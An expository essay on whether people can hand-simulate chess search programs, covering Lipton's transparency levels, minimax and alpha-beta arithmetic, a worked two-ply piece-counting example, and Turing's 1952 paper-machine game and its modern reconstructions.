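# Simulatability and chess search: why people can follow a shallow search and not a full one

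## How chess programs search and what it means to simulate one

An algorithm is simulatable if a person can take its input and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) proposed simulatability as the strictest sense in which a machine-learning model is transparent. In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) applied the idea to search algorithms, which compare possible futures before choosing an action. Their example was a chess program that looks only two moves ahead and judges positions by counting pieces.

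A patient person with a board and a pencil could work out the next move of a program that runs a shallow search, but nobody could do the same for a modern engine that examines millions of positions a second. The difference is how much calculation one move requires. Both programs follow exact rules, and anyone can read the source code of some of the strongest engines. Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a machine of the kind he described would always make the same move in the same position unless its designer added a random element, which he recommended so that an opponent could not win the same game repeatedly. He also remarked that the designer can in principle calculate the machine's move in any position, and so "in a sense" can play as well as the machine does, except that the calculation would take too long.

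### A search small enough for paper

A chess program searches by starting from the current position and generating the positions that could follow. These positions form a branching structure called the game tree, and the positions where the program stops searching are its leaves. One move by one player is a ply. Chess players usually count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, so "two moves ahead" can mean two plies or four. In Shannon's paper it means four.

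In principle no program would have to stop early. Every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly, and a search to the end of every possible game would find out which. Shannon put the number of variations from the starting position at about 10¹²⁰ and gave up on that idea. A practical program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a score without looking further ahead. Shannon offered one as an illustration, which adds up points for each side and takes the difference:

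score = White's points − Black's points

A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king is worth 200, so losing it outweighs everything else on the board. Each side then loses 0.5 for every weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and gains 0.1 for every legal move it has. Shannon left room for further terms. A score of +1 means roughly that White is a pawn ahead.

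This example uses a two-ply tree with invented leaf scores. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 |
| A | A2 | +1 |
| B | B1 | −2 |
| B | B2 | +9 |

Minimax is the rule that scores a move on the assumption that each side always picks its best reply. It works back from the leaves. Black prefers low scores and would answer A with A2 and B with B1, so A is worth +1 and B is worth −2. White prefers high scores and plays A. In symbols, the value of the position is max(min(3, 1), min(−2, 9)) = max(1, −2) = 1. The +9 for B2, a blunder that would lose Black's queen, doesn't affect the result, however likely the blunder is. Deeper searches repeat the alternation, so Shannon's four-ply strategy takes a maximum of minimums of maximums of minimums.

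The principal variation is the line of play in which both sides choose the moves the search rates best, here A and then A2. Engines commonly display it next to the score. It contains two of the six moves in this tree and leaves out B1, the reply that makes White reject B.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as minimax with less work by skipping branches that cannot change the result. If the program has scored A at +1 and then finds that B1 is −2, Black can hold B to −2 or lower. That is worse for White than +1, so the program skips B2 and evaluates only three of the four leaves. The saving depends on the order, and a program that starts with B, or looks at B2 before B1, has to evaluate all four. For a tree with an even number of plies, the same number of moves in every position, and N leaves in total, the best order requires evaluating 2√N − 1 leaves, which is three for the small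 tree. With Shannon's estimate of about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a six-ply search has 729 million leaves, and pruning in the best case cuts them to about 54,000.

People do something similar without being taught, since a player who has found one good answer to a bad move seldom looks for a second. ChessProgramming.org's page *Alpha Beta* quotes John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, as saying that alpha-beta pruning characterises human play, but that early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, missed it. Pruning shortens a search done by hand but adds some bookkeeping, because the person has to carry the best scores found so far into every new branch. It also leaves rejected moves without an exact score. After the cut, the search has shown only that B is worth −2 or less. If the leaf at B2 had been −50, the program would have stopped at the same place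 and played the same move.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree by repeated sampling and spends more samples on moves that look promising. Each round follows the existing tree downwards, mostly along moves with good results so far but sometimes along moves with few samples. It then adds a new position and estimates its worth, in the classic version by playing random moves to the end of a game. Finally, it updates the average result of every move on the path. On the small tree, the first few samples would probably favour B, whose two leaves average +3.5 against +2 for A. As more samples go to Black's better reply, B1, the average for B falls towards −2 and the search shifts to A. Baier and Kaisers write that MCTS can handle huge search spaces, provides an approximate answer whenever the user stops it, and provably converges to optimal behaviour in many settings. They also note that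 different runs of the same MCTS algorithm on the same problem might build different trees and reach different decisions. To repeat a run by hand, a person would need the rules and a record of the random draws.

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and in particular kept repeating that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a training procedure fits a model's parameters to labelled examples so that the model can predict labels for new cases. He sorted the proposals in the literature into two families, transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model, whether or not they understand how it works.

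Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency. Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction. Decomposability applies to the parts and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive meaning, as when a node in a medical decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

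A model can have one of these properties and lack another. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton observed that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks. We can still prove that training such a model converges, but its inputs no longer mean much to a person, so it is no longer decomposable.

Lipton divides simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one answer. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which may have many nodes even though each prediction follows a single short path from the root to a leaf. Shannon's paper contains an extreme case, a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every possible chess position. He dismissed the idea because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. The dictionary would be too large to read or even store, but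 anyone with a way to find the right page could easily look up a move.

Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argued that human cognition has such limited capacity that the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). Someone who would allow ten minutes and someone who would allow a month differ by a factor of about 4,000, but many cases fall outside even that range. At one evaluation a minute, the six-ply search without pruning would take nearly 1,400 years of uninterrupted work. With the best possible pruning, it would take a little over five weeks, and people could fairly disagree about whether that is reasonable. For comparison, Shannon cites an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had a chess master think aloud over a position. The master examined sixteen variations and 44 positions in all.

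Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, because human capacity is limited. He argued that a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree, though these are the usual candidates for interpretability, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still apply the labels to whole classes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen methods for tabular data and assigned each a primary level, such as simulatability for decision trees and decomposability for linear regression. This is harmless as shorthand for a method's usual strength. Billa and colleagues also look at structural proxies such as the number of terms or the size of a tree, which are closer to Lipton's point because they vary between models of the same class.

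Lipton's other family covers verbal accounts, visualisations, comparisons with similar cases and approximations that hold only near one input. Baier and Kaisers use the less ambiguous term "external" for these techniques, because "post hoc" in their own paper means an explanation that comes after the search has finished. An external explanation comes from a separate method that leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the algorithm loses none of its performance. The weakness of such explanations is faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the algorithm computed. Lipton's example is a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the choices into words. The words may be plausible and still misdescribe how the first model chose. Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, have concluded that designers should prefer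 transparent models where the stakes are high. Lipton was less worried about opacity itself, pointing out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency and that their explanations of themselves are also external.

### The three levels applied to search

Simulatability is the easiest concept to apply to chess programs. The input is a position, the parameters are the depth limit and the coefficients of the evaluation function, and the output is a move. The two subtypes, one based on the program's size and the other on the computation needed for a move, lead to opposite conclusions. Shannon outlined a complete program in a few pages, as nine subprograms and a master routine, so it is small enough to take in. But at six ply, the computation for a single move is too long for a person to work through. The dictionary of positions is too large to take in but requires little computation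 per move. A claim that a search program is simulatable therefore needs to specify the measure, and for anyone who wants to work out an actual move, the measure that matters is computation.

One could reply that people need to understand the game tree, not the program text. Baier and Kaisers take roughly this view in *Explainable Search* and treat the search tree as the black box. They observe that trees are known for being readable, but that this depends on their size. A search tree with thousands of nodes, many of them carrying statistics, is hard to understand even for the algorithm's designer, and a chess student has no chance of understanding it in real time. Search trees also differ from the decision trees that Lipton discussed. A doctor who has studied a decision tree can use it again for the next patient, but a chess program builds a new tree for each position, so hours spent studying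 one tree do little to help a person understand the next.

Decomposability fits chess search well, at least when the program has a hand-written evaluation function. Every node is a chess position, every branch is a legal move, and the terms of Shannon's formula are things that players already talk about. This remains true however large the tree grows, so a search can be fully decomposable and still far too large for anyone to simulate. Lipton's warning against taking the meaning of parts on trust also applies here. In his example, the weight linking flu risk to vaccination in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and other sources of vulnerability. Shannon admitted that his coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1 were rough estimates, so a reader knows what they multiply but not why they have those values. He also noted that the score means nothing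 in the middle of an exchange. When White has captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, which is misleading even though each term has a clear meaning.

Lipton's criterion of algorithmic transparency does not apply to a hand-written search, because it concerns the training procedure and such a search has none. The nearest equivalents are proofs about the search itself, for instance that alpha-beta pruning returns the same value as full minimax, or that MCTS converges. These guarantees are valuable, but they cover how the program finds a move, not where its coefficients came from. Shannon considered a higher-level program that would adjust the coefficients according to the results of past games. Such a program learns, so Lipton's criterion would apply to it. Lipton did not pursue such cases himself, and in 2018 he still listed reinforcement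 learning, in which a system learns from the outcomes of its own actions, as future work.

Later writers have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) defines it as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to any given output. Shannon's program easily meets that definition. The paper also treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. For example, if a program counts pieces using values produced by a poorly understood tuning method, a person could do its calculations by hand but would have no guarantee about the tuning method. Lipton's narrower sense is more useful for chess because it separates how a program obtained its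 evaluation function from how it searches.

### Reproducing, predicting and justifying a move

Someone who wants to understand a chess program's move may want to reproduce it, predict it, or know why it is good. Simulatability is about reproducing it. The person follows the program's rules and arrives at the same move, even if it is a blunder, without having to make any chess judgments of their own.

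To predict a program's move, a person only has to get the right answer, by any method. Reproducing the search is one method, usually the slowest. Another is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which a person treats the machine as though it had beliefs and goals, assumes it will behave rationally, and checks whether the resulting predictions come true. *The Intentional Stance*, a page of course notes from Lancaster University, illustrates this with chess computers. The predictions are often right. For example, a player who expects an engine to recapture a queen will nearly always be correct, without examining a single leaf. But a very shallow program will walk into a trap one ply beyond its search, so assuming rational play gives the wrong prediction there, while calculating the search by hand gives the right one. Against an engine much stronger than the person,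 the assumption may be correct but of little use, because the person doesn't know what the best move is.

Knowing why a move is good is different again. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was reached. The survey also uses Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why". "How come?" is about the process that led to something, and "what for?" is about the reason for it. In the small tree, the complete answer to "how come?" is that the program plays A because min(3, 1) is greater than min(−2, 9). This arithmetic doesn't answer "what for?", which is a question about chess. A score of +1 means that White comes out ahead by the program's own formula, but a strong player might disagree with the formula about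 whether that advantage is worth anything in the position.

People rarely want the complete answer. Miller reports broad agreement that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people who ask them want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the foil. "Why A rather than B?" is easier to answer than "Why A?" because the answer can leave out whatever does not bear on the difference. Here the answer needs three leaves, two to show that both replies to A are worth at least +1 and one to show that a reply to B is worse than that for White. Alpha-beta pruning evaluated those same three leaves, so the pruned search contains a full proof of the choice and very little else. In a real game the corresponding proof can run to many thousands of leaves, and whoever explains the move has to select from it or replace it with something else.

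Someone explaining a move may then be tempted to say whatever convinces. Miller acknowledges that if the purpose of an explanation is to win trust, a persuasive account might serve better than the true cause. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review, warns that relying heavily on justification can turn into persuasion. A chess coach might say that A is strong because it pins Black's knight to the king. That may be sound advice to a student, but it is false as an account of a program that only counts pieces, because no part of the program's calculation deals with pins.

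## A program that looks two moves ahead and counts pieces

Baier and Kaisers give their chess example in only one sentence, because their own work explains searches at full strength. The sentence conveys the idea, but nobody could work out a move from it. It doesn't specify the value of each piece, whether two moves means two plies or four, or how to choose between moves with equal scores.

### A complete set of rules

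On a chessboard, the letters a to h name the columns and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows. With that notation, these rules fully specify a two-ply version for White:

1. List White's legal moves, writing each as the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches (e3e4), and put the list in alphabetical order.
2. For each move, list Black's legal replies. Score the position after each reply as White's points minus Black's, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Checkmate costs the losing side 200 points, and stalemate scores 0.
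3. Give each White move the lowest score among Black's replies. If the move ends the game, use the score of the final position.
4. Play the move with the highest score. If several moves share it, play the one that comes first in the list.

For Black, the roles are reversed. A four-ply version adds one more move by each side before the scoring.

The piece values are Shannon's. If the program literally counted pieces, each would be worth 1, and a queen for a pawn would be an even trade. Even with Shannon's values, this is about as simple as an evaluation function gets. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, treats counting the material difference as the simplest case and adds that better play also requires positional factors such as pawn structure.

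The alphabetical rule for ties has nothing to do with chess, but the program needs some rule of this kind. Shannon's master routine compares two moves and rejects the one with the smaller evaluation, but this doesn't settle what to do when the evaluations are equal. His formula also gives points for mobility, so exact ties should be fairly uncommon, but they are very common when the program counts only pieces. A random choice would also break ties, but then two people could follow the rules correctly and arrive at different moves.

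### How long two moves take

Marsland puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35, slightly above Shannon's estimate of 30. With 35 moves in every position, a two-ply search has 35² = 1,225 leaves and a four-ply search has 35⁴ = 1,500,625.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces these numbers. For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of leaves is

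b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. To establish the exact value of a position, a search has to show that White can get at least that much and that White can't get more. Showing that White can get at least that much takes one good move at each of White's turns and every possible reply by Black, which gives b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. Showing that White can't get more takes every possible White move and one good reply to each, which gives b^⌈d/2⌉. The leaf at the end of the principal variation belongs to both sets, so the formula subtracts 1. At two plies, this means checking all 35 replies to the best move and one reply to each of the other 34 moves, or 69 leaves.

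The result is older than the paper people usually cite for it. Edwards and Hart credited it to Levin in *The α-β Heuristic* (1963), an MIT memo. Their example is a four-ply tree with three moves in every position, where 17 of the 81 leaves are enough. Marsland considers the proof by Moore and Knuth in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (1975) the most elegant.

Suppose a person needs ten seconds per leaf to make the moves on a board, count the pieces, write down the score and take the moves back. The times below assume no breaks or mistakes.

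| Depth | Leaves, full search | Time | Leaves, best pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 1,225 | 3.4 hours | 69 | 11.5 minutes |
| 3 plies | 42,875 | 5 days | 1,259 | 3.5 hours |
| 4 plies | 1,500,625 | 174 days | 2,449 | 6.8 hours |

"Two moves ahead" can therefore mean less than twelve minutes of work or almost six months of nonstop work, which would take about seventeen months at eight hours a day. The longest time is roughly 22,000 times the shortest, so the phrase alone covers more than four of the "several orders of magnitude" that Lipton allowed for. The program is simulatable by almost any standard if the phrase means two plies, but if it means four, only someone who prunes well and has a whole day to spend on one move can simulate it.

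The pruned figures are also minimums. They assume that the person tries the best move first in every position, and anyone who could do that reliably wouldn't need the search. Programs come close to this by sorting their moves. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) reports tests of strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In the chess program, at positions where pruning occurred, the first move tried caused the cutoff more than 90 per cent of the time far from the leaves and roughly 90 per cent near them. That program could look up the best moves from its earlier, shallower searches, whereas a person would have to keep notes. Plaat and colleagues also found that move order matters most at even depths, and both readings of "two moves" are even depths.

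A person can make the search easier to follow by trying captures first, starting with the most valuable piece that can be taken. Marsland quotes a 1972 recommendation that programs use this order, because a capture often refutes a bad move. The order works especially well when the score depends only on the pieces.

### A knight that the program counts as lost

White has a king on g1, a knight on d4 and a pawn on e3. Black has a king on g8 and a bishop on g7. It is White's turn, and the count is 4 − 3 = +1.

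Black's bishop on g7 attacks White's knight on d4 along the diagonal. The pawn on e3 guards the knight, because pawns capture diagonally and it could recapture on d4. If Black takes the knight and White takes the bishop, White is still a pawn ahead. The knight is safe as long as the pawn stays on e3.

White has fourteen legal moves: eight with the knight, five with the king and one with the pawn. These are their scores at three different depths:

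| White's move | 2 plies | 3 plies | 4 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight knight moves | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| King to f1, f2, g2 or h1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| King to h2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Pawn from e3 to e4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

At two plies, every move that leaves the knight on d4 scores −2, because the search stops after Black's bishop takes the knight, when White has a pawn against a bishop (1 − 3). The third ply adds White's recapture and corrects the score of all five king moves. Only the pawn move still scores −2, correctly, because a pawn on e4 no longer guards d4.

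A person who can follow the two-ply rules can predict this error without working through a position. Black always makes the last move in the search, so the program never counts a White recapture and gives no value to guarding a piece. Suppose Black attacks White's guarded knight with a bishop and also attacks an unguarded pawn, and White has no move that deals with both threats. The program compares a loss of 3 with a loss of 1, moves the knight and lets Black take the pawn. A sensible player would save the pawn and allow the exchange of knight for bishop. Baier and Kaisers use an immediate recapture in chess as an example of an obvious refutation that a human player could point out to a search program.

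The two-ply program misjudges five of the fourteen moves, but the error may not show in the move it plays. When ties are broken alphabetically, the program moves its knight to b3 at two, three and four plies. If ties went to the last move in the list instead, it would move its knight to f5 at two plies, its king to h2 at three and its king to h1 at four.

The score for the king's move to h2 shows that the error can recur in a deeper search. Black replies with bishop to e5, check, and White has to move the king again. Black then takes the knight on the fourth ply, and a search that stops there misses White's recapture on the fifth. If the search covers an odd number of plies, White moves last and the error favours White. A one-ply program would take a guarded pawn with its queen, because its search would stop before the opponent took the queen.

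Shannon proposed stopping the search only at reasonably stable positions. He counted a position as unstable if, for example, a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, or a piece has more attackers than defenders. After the bishop takes on d4, the pawn on e3 attacks it, so the search would continue and find the recapture. Marsland calls such an extension a quiescence search and notes that there is no theory for choosing which moves to include. A person would need more rules to follow it and could no longer tell in advance how deep each line goes.

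Even that doesn't remove every error of this kind. Marsland describes the horizon effect, in which delaying moves push a loss beyond the depth where the search stops. In his example, a program will lose its queen whatever it does, but an eight-ply search might give up four pawns to block the attack and still score the queen as safe.

### Why simulation can be quicker than the leaf count suggests

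The two-ply tree for the knight position has 163 leaves, and scoring them at ten seconds each would take about 27 minutes. If the person starts at the top of the alphabetical list, pruning cuts this to 26 leaves and a little over four minutes. But most people who know the rules could find the scores in well under a minute, because only captures affect them. White has nothing to capture, and Black can capture only the knight, and only on d4. Any knight move therefore scores +1, and every other move scores −2.

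The same reasoning works for any two-ply search that counts pieces. Leaving aside checkmate, stalemate and pawns that reach the far end of the board:

score of a move = present count + value of what the move captures − value of Black's best capture in reply

A person can check what Black could capture after each of White's 35 moves instead of scoring all 1,225 leaves. Most of the answers will be the same, since a typical move doesn't affect which pieces Black attacks. The person can therefore start by listing the captures Black would have if White did nothing, then look for moves that change the list.

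Whether this still counts as simulation is debatable. Lipton's definition requires the person to step through every calculation, and someone who looks only at captures skips most of them. But the shortcut always gives the same scores as the full search, so a programmer could build it into the program without changing its moves. This suggests that the number of leaves is a poor measure of simulatability unless we also know how much of the work is redundant. A person who takes the shortcut still knows exactly why the program rejects a move, unlike someone who guesses correctly.

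At four plies, the shortcut helps much less, because quiet moves can prepare captures. The bishop's check on e5 captures nothing, but it is why the king's move to h2 scores −2. A person has to examine quiet moves as well, and there are far more of them than captures. Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same position. Plaat and colleagues point out that this happens often in chess, since each move affects only a few squares. Programs store positions to avoid searching them again, but for a person working by hand, checking each new position against a list of hundreds could easily take longer than counting the pieces.

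### Positions with nothing to take

At the start of a game, White has 20 legal moves and Black has 20 replies to each. Neither side can capture anything within two plies, so all 400 leaves score 0 and every White move ties. The program plays a2a3, moving the pawn at the left edge one square forward, because that move comes first alphabetically. Working through the full search would take 67 minutes and correctly reproduce the move, but it would explain no more about the choice than the tie rule does.

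If Black then moves the king's pawn from e7 to e5, this opens a diagonal for the bishop on f8, which now attacks the pawn on a3. White guards that pawn with another pawn, a knight and a rook. The program still moves it to a4, because White's other 18 legal moves all score −1. This time the search does explain the move, although the reason is bad. A person who had worked out the consequences of the two-ply rule could have predicted the move.

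Adding terms to the evaluation function could break the ties. Shannon's bonus of 0.1 for each legal move would make the program prefer openings that free its pieces, a reason chess players would recognise. But quiet moves would then change the score, so the shortcut through captures would no longer work. To find the program's first move, a person would have to count both sides' legal moves at up to 400 leaves, which would take more than ten seconds a leaf.

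## Turing's hand-run chess program of 1952

Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne designed a program, now usually called Turochamp, that used positional terms to break such ties. The first version dates from 1948. Turing worked out the program's moves by hand for a whole game. He also began to code it for the Ferranti Mark 1 computer at Manchester but never finished. For about fifty years, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out the program's moves was to calculate them by hand.

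### The rules

Turing set out the rules in a typescript for a 1953 book, and Copeland (2004) printed the typescript in *The Essential Turing*. The program plays White and considers every legal move and every reply by Black, a depth of two plies. After that it follows only the moves Turing called "considerable": recaptures, captures of an undefended piece, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. Either side may decline to capture if it is better off without capturing. This second stage is an early form of what Marsland calls a quiescence search.

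Turing gave pawns, knights and rooks the same values as Shannon did, but he valued a bishop at 3½ and a queen at 10. Shannon subtracted Black's total from White's, but Turing divided White's total by Black's, because a ratio encourages the side that is ahead to exchange pieces. If White leads by 20 to 15 and the players exchange queens, the difference is still 5, but the ratio rises from 1.33 to 2.

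When several moves share the best ratio, the program picks the one with the highest "position-play" value, which adds up these terms:

- For a queen, rook, bishop or knight, the square root of the number of moves it can make, with a capture counting as two moves.
- For a rook, bishop or knight, 1 if another piece or pawn defends it and 1.5 if at least two do.
- For the king, the square root of the number of moves it can make, minus the square root of the number a queen could make from the same square. The second part measures how exposed the king is.
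- For castling, a move that brings the king and a rook together into a safer formation, 1 for keeping the right to do it, 1 more if it is possible next move and 1 more for doing it.
- For a pawn, 0.2 for each rank it has advanced and 0.3 if something other than a pawn defends it.
- For attacks on Black's king, 1 for threatening checkmate and 0.5 for giving check.

To save work, Turing applied these terms only to the position immediately after White's move. At the start of a game, that means 20 positional scores instead of 400.

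Later accounts differ on the search depth, though Turing's text supports two plies. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) refers to a three-ply search, but in *Alan Turing plays Garry Kasparov at chess 58 years after his death*, the chess-software company ChessBase described its version of the program as searching two plies.

The time per move is also uncertain. Friedel and Kasparov give it as more than half an hour in one place and fifteen to twenty minutes in another. Over 29 moves, the first estimate comes to more than fourteen hours and the second to between seven and ten. Turing guessed that a man would need 45 seconds to count the possible moves in a position that has 30. Doing that once for each of 30 candidate moves would take about 22 minutes, without examining any captures. A person can save time by recalculating only the terms that a move changes,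 but fifteen minutes a move still leaves little time for checking.

### The game against Glennie

In 1952 Turing played the program's moves against Alick Glennie, a colleague whom he described as a weak player who did not know the system. The program lost in 29 moves. On its last move, it took a pawn with its queen, and Glennie, playing Black, replied by moving a rook to the same file, which pinned the queen against its king. Because the rook move captured nothing, the program's rules ended the two-ply search there and counted the pawn as won. The search did not reach the loss of the queen two plies later.

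Turing wrote that his program was "quite defenceless" against forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and he annotated some of its moves with remarks such as "Heads in the sand!" He also wrote the gain in position-play value next to many moves, with an asterisk if every other move scored lower.

The record of the game is not entirely reliable, because the moves in the typescript differ from the published ones from move 21 onwards. In the typescript, the game ends in checkmate at move 29. Friedel and Kasparov assume that Turing later corrected his draft from a surviving record.

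### A first move that the rules reject

In 2004 Mathias Feist, a programmer at ChessBase, wrote an engine from Turing's description and tried to replay the game, but the engine did not reproduce all of Turing's moves. The article by Friedel and Kasparov counts ten deviations, but its annotated game score marks eleven, at moves 1, 5, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 23, 27 and 29. The text also discusses a deviation at move 4, where the score marks none. After searching for the error for some weeks, the team consulted Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess. He wrote his own version from Turing's instructions, and it produced most of the same deviations.

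The first move is the easiest to check. Turing moved the king's pawn two squares, to e4, and both engines move it one square, to e3. Nothing can be captured yet, so only the positional terms matter. These are the changes from the starting position:

| Term | Pawn to e4 | Pawn to e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen can make 4 moves | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Bishop can make 5 moves | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Knight can make 3 moves, up from 2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
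| King can make 1 move | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| King's exposure | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Pawn's advance | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Only pawns, if anything, now defend the pawn | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 4.4 |

With the pawn on e4, a queen on the king's square could move to e2 or e3, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.4 points. With the pawn on e3, the queen could move only to e2, so the penalty is 1 point. Compared with e4, moving the pawn to e3 scores 0.2 less for the pawn's advance and 0.4 more for the king's safety.

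Turing correctly recorded 4.2 for his move, including the king-safety term, but he was wrong to give it an asterisk. Feist attributes the mistake to Turing never working out the alternative's score. Turing probably saw that the alternative differed only in advancing the pawn less far, and rejected it without noticing that the king-safety term also changed. As a chess player, he also knew that the king is in no danger on the first move, so he would have had no reason to check.

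### Misreadings, shortcuts and fatigue

When Friedel told Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, that the engine might have a bug, Michie told him to look for it in Turing instead: "Alan did not care about details; he was interested in the general principle." Champernowne also admitted that "we were a bit slapdash" and that the arithmetic was "extremely tedious with pencil and paper". His full letter, which Copeland reprints, is about a 1948 trial in which his wife, a beginner, played against the system and lost, although Friedel and Kasparov apply the remarks to the 1952 game with Glennie. The scoring rules he remembered also differed, giving one point for each available move instead of a square root. His remarks therefore show only how such a session tends to go.

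Michie's answer gives the reconstruction too much credit. At move four Turing brought a knight out to f3 and recorded a gain of 2.0. Friedel and Kasparov calculate only 0.8 for this move and 1.1 for taking Black's pawn on e5, which they say the engine prefers. But their sum for the knight move leaves out 0.5 for the knight's second defender, 0.5 for a second defender of the bishop on f1, and 0.2 because the knight's possible capture counts as two moves. Adding these gives Turing's 2.0. Their sum for the pawn capture includes 0.6 for changes to Black's pawns and king safety, which have no value in Turing's text. By his rules the capture is worth 0.8, so he chose correctly between the two. In the annotated game score, the engine's choice matches Turing's, so the mistake may be only in the article's hand calculation.

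The article also relies on Champernowne's recollection that the search followed captures until no more were possible, but Turing's own definition is narrower. To show that his fifth move, bishop to d2, loses a pawn, the article gives a line in which a black bishop takes a defended knight partway through a series of exchanges. That capture isn't "considerable", because the knight is defended and worth less than the bishop, so Turing's search would have stopped before it. Turing may still have made a mistake. If Black takes the knight at once, which the rules do cover, and White recaptures, Black can then take an undefended pawn. The search includes this last capture only if "piece" in Turing's rule includes pawns, which he doesn't specify.

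A second reconstruction makes it possible to separate some of these causes. PyTuroChamp's *Comparison to historical games* reports that this program, with the settings that match the game best, differs from Turing at twelve moves. Comparing its list with ChessBase's gives this result:

| Turing's move agrees with | Number of moves |
|---|---|
| Both programs | 13 |
| One program only | 9 |
| Neither program | 7 |

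In the nine cases in the middle row, at least one program must have departed from the rules or implemented a different reading of them, so these moves are poor evidence against Turing. They include the final blunder with the queen, which PyTuroChamp reproduces at two plies and ChessBase's engine avoids. Of the seven moves that neither program plays, the two programs choose the same replacement for only four, at moves 1, 17, 22 and 27. The agreement at move 17 disappears if PyTuroChamp divides the piece totals, as Turing specified, instead of subtracting them. That leaves moves 1, 22 and 27, where the programs clearly agree on a move other than Turing's, and only move 1 comes with a full calculation that a reader can check.

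Turing claimed that if someone can explain a calculation "quite unambiguously in English", a programmer can always write it for a digital computer. The disagreement between the two programs suggests that his own explanation was ambiguous, although bugs could account for some of the differences. PyTuroChamp reports a suspicion that ChessBase's engine has a bug, because in its 2012 game against former world champion Garry Kasparov it moved a knight to h3, when the knight would have had more moves on f3. This is weak evidence, since a knight on f3 would have blocked the queen and lowered the queen's score.

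The first move is still best explained as a shortcut. Turing skipped a move that looked worse but was better by his own rules. Friedel and Kasparov say that he was using alpha-beta pruning without knowing it, because he didn't bother to work out exactly how bad an inferior move was. But alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search, so his shortcut is closer to the intuitive selection that any chess player makes, which can miss the best move.

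Fatigue, which Friedel suggested to Michie, fits the later deviations better. Nine of the eleven deviations in ChessBase's score come at move 15 or later, as do eight of PyTuroChamp's twelve. If Turing played the game in one sitting, he would have spent at least three and a half hours calculating by then. But there were also more captures to follow by that stage, and so more places where two readings of the rules could diverge. The timing alone doesn't show whether fatigue or ambiguous rules caused the deviations.

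Turing also made an error early in the game. The typescript lists 3.1 for the program's third move, but the correct value under the rules is 2.6. The difference is the 0.5 that a knight loses when the pawn move removes one of its two defenders. Turing may have overlooked this loss or copied the 3.1 from the line above, where it is correct. Both reconstructions produce the same third move as he did, so the error probably didn't affect the choice of move.

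### Knowing the rules and carrying them out

MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing's *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* records that in 1950 Turing recommended "paper machines" of this kind to other researchers as "easy, instructive and entertaining", and added that anyone could make one. He was right if the aim was to learn how such a program behaves. He could say what each term was for and which threats the search would miss, and he could explain that at move four the program rejected a bishop move with a higher positional score because Black would have won a pawn. Although nobody could have understood the principle better, he did not always produce the move that his own rules required.

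Half an hour a move is reasonable by most standards, but Lipton's definition doesn't account for how often the person gets the right answer. Suppose each move requires scoring 30 positions on 15 terms, or 450 small calculations. Someone who gets 999 in every 1,000 right will make at least one mistake on more than a third of the moves. Many of these mistakes won't change the choice of move, but some could, since the margin on the first move was only 0.2.

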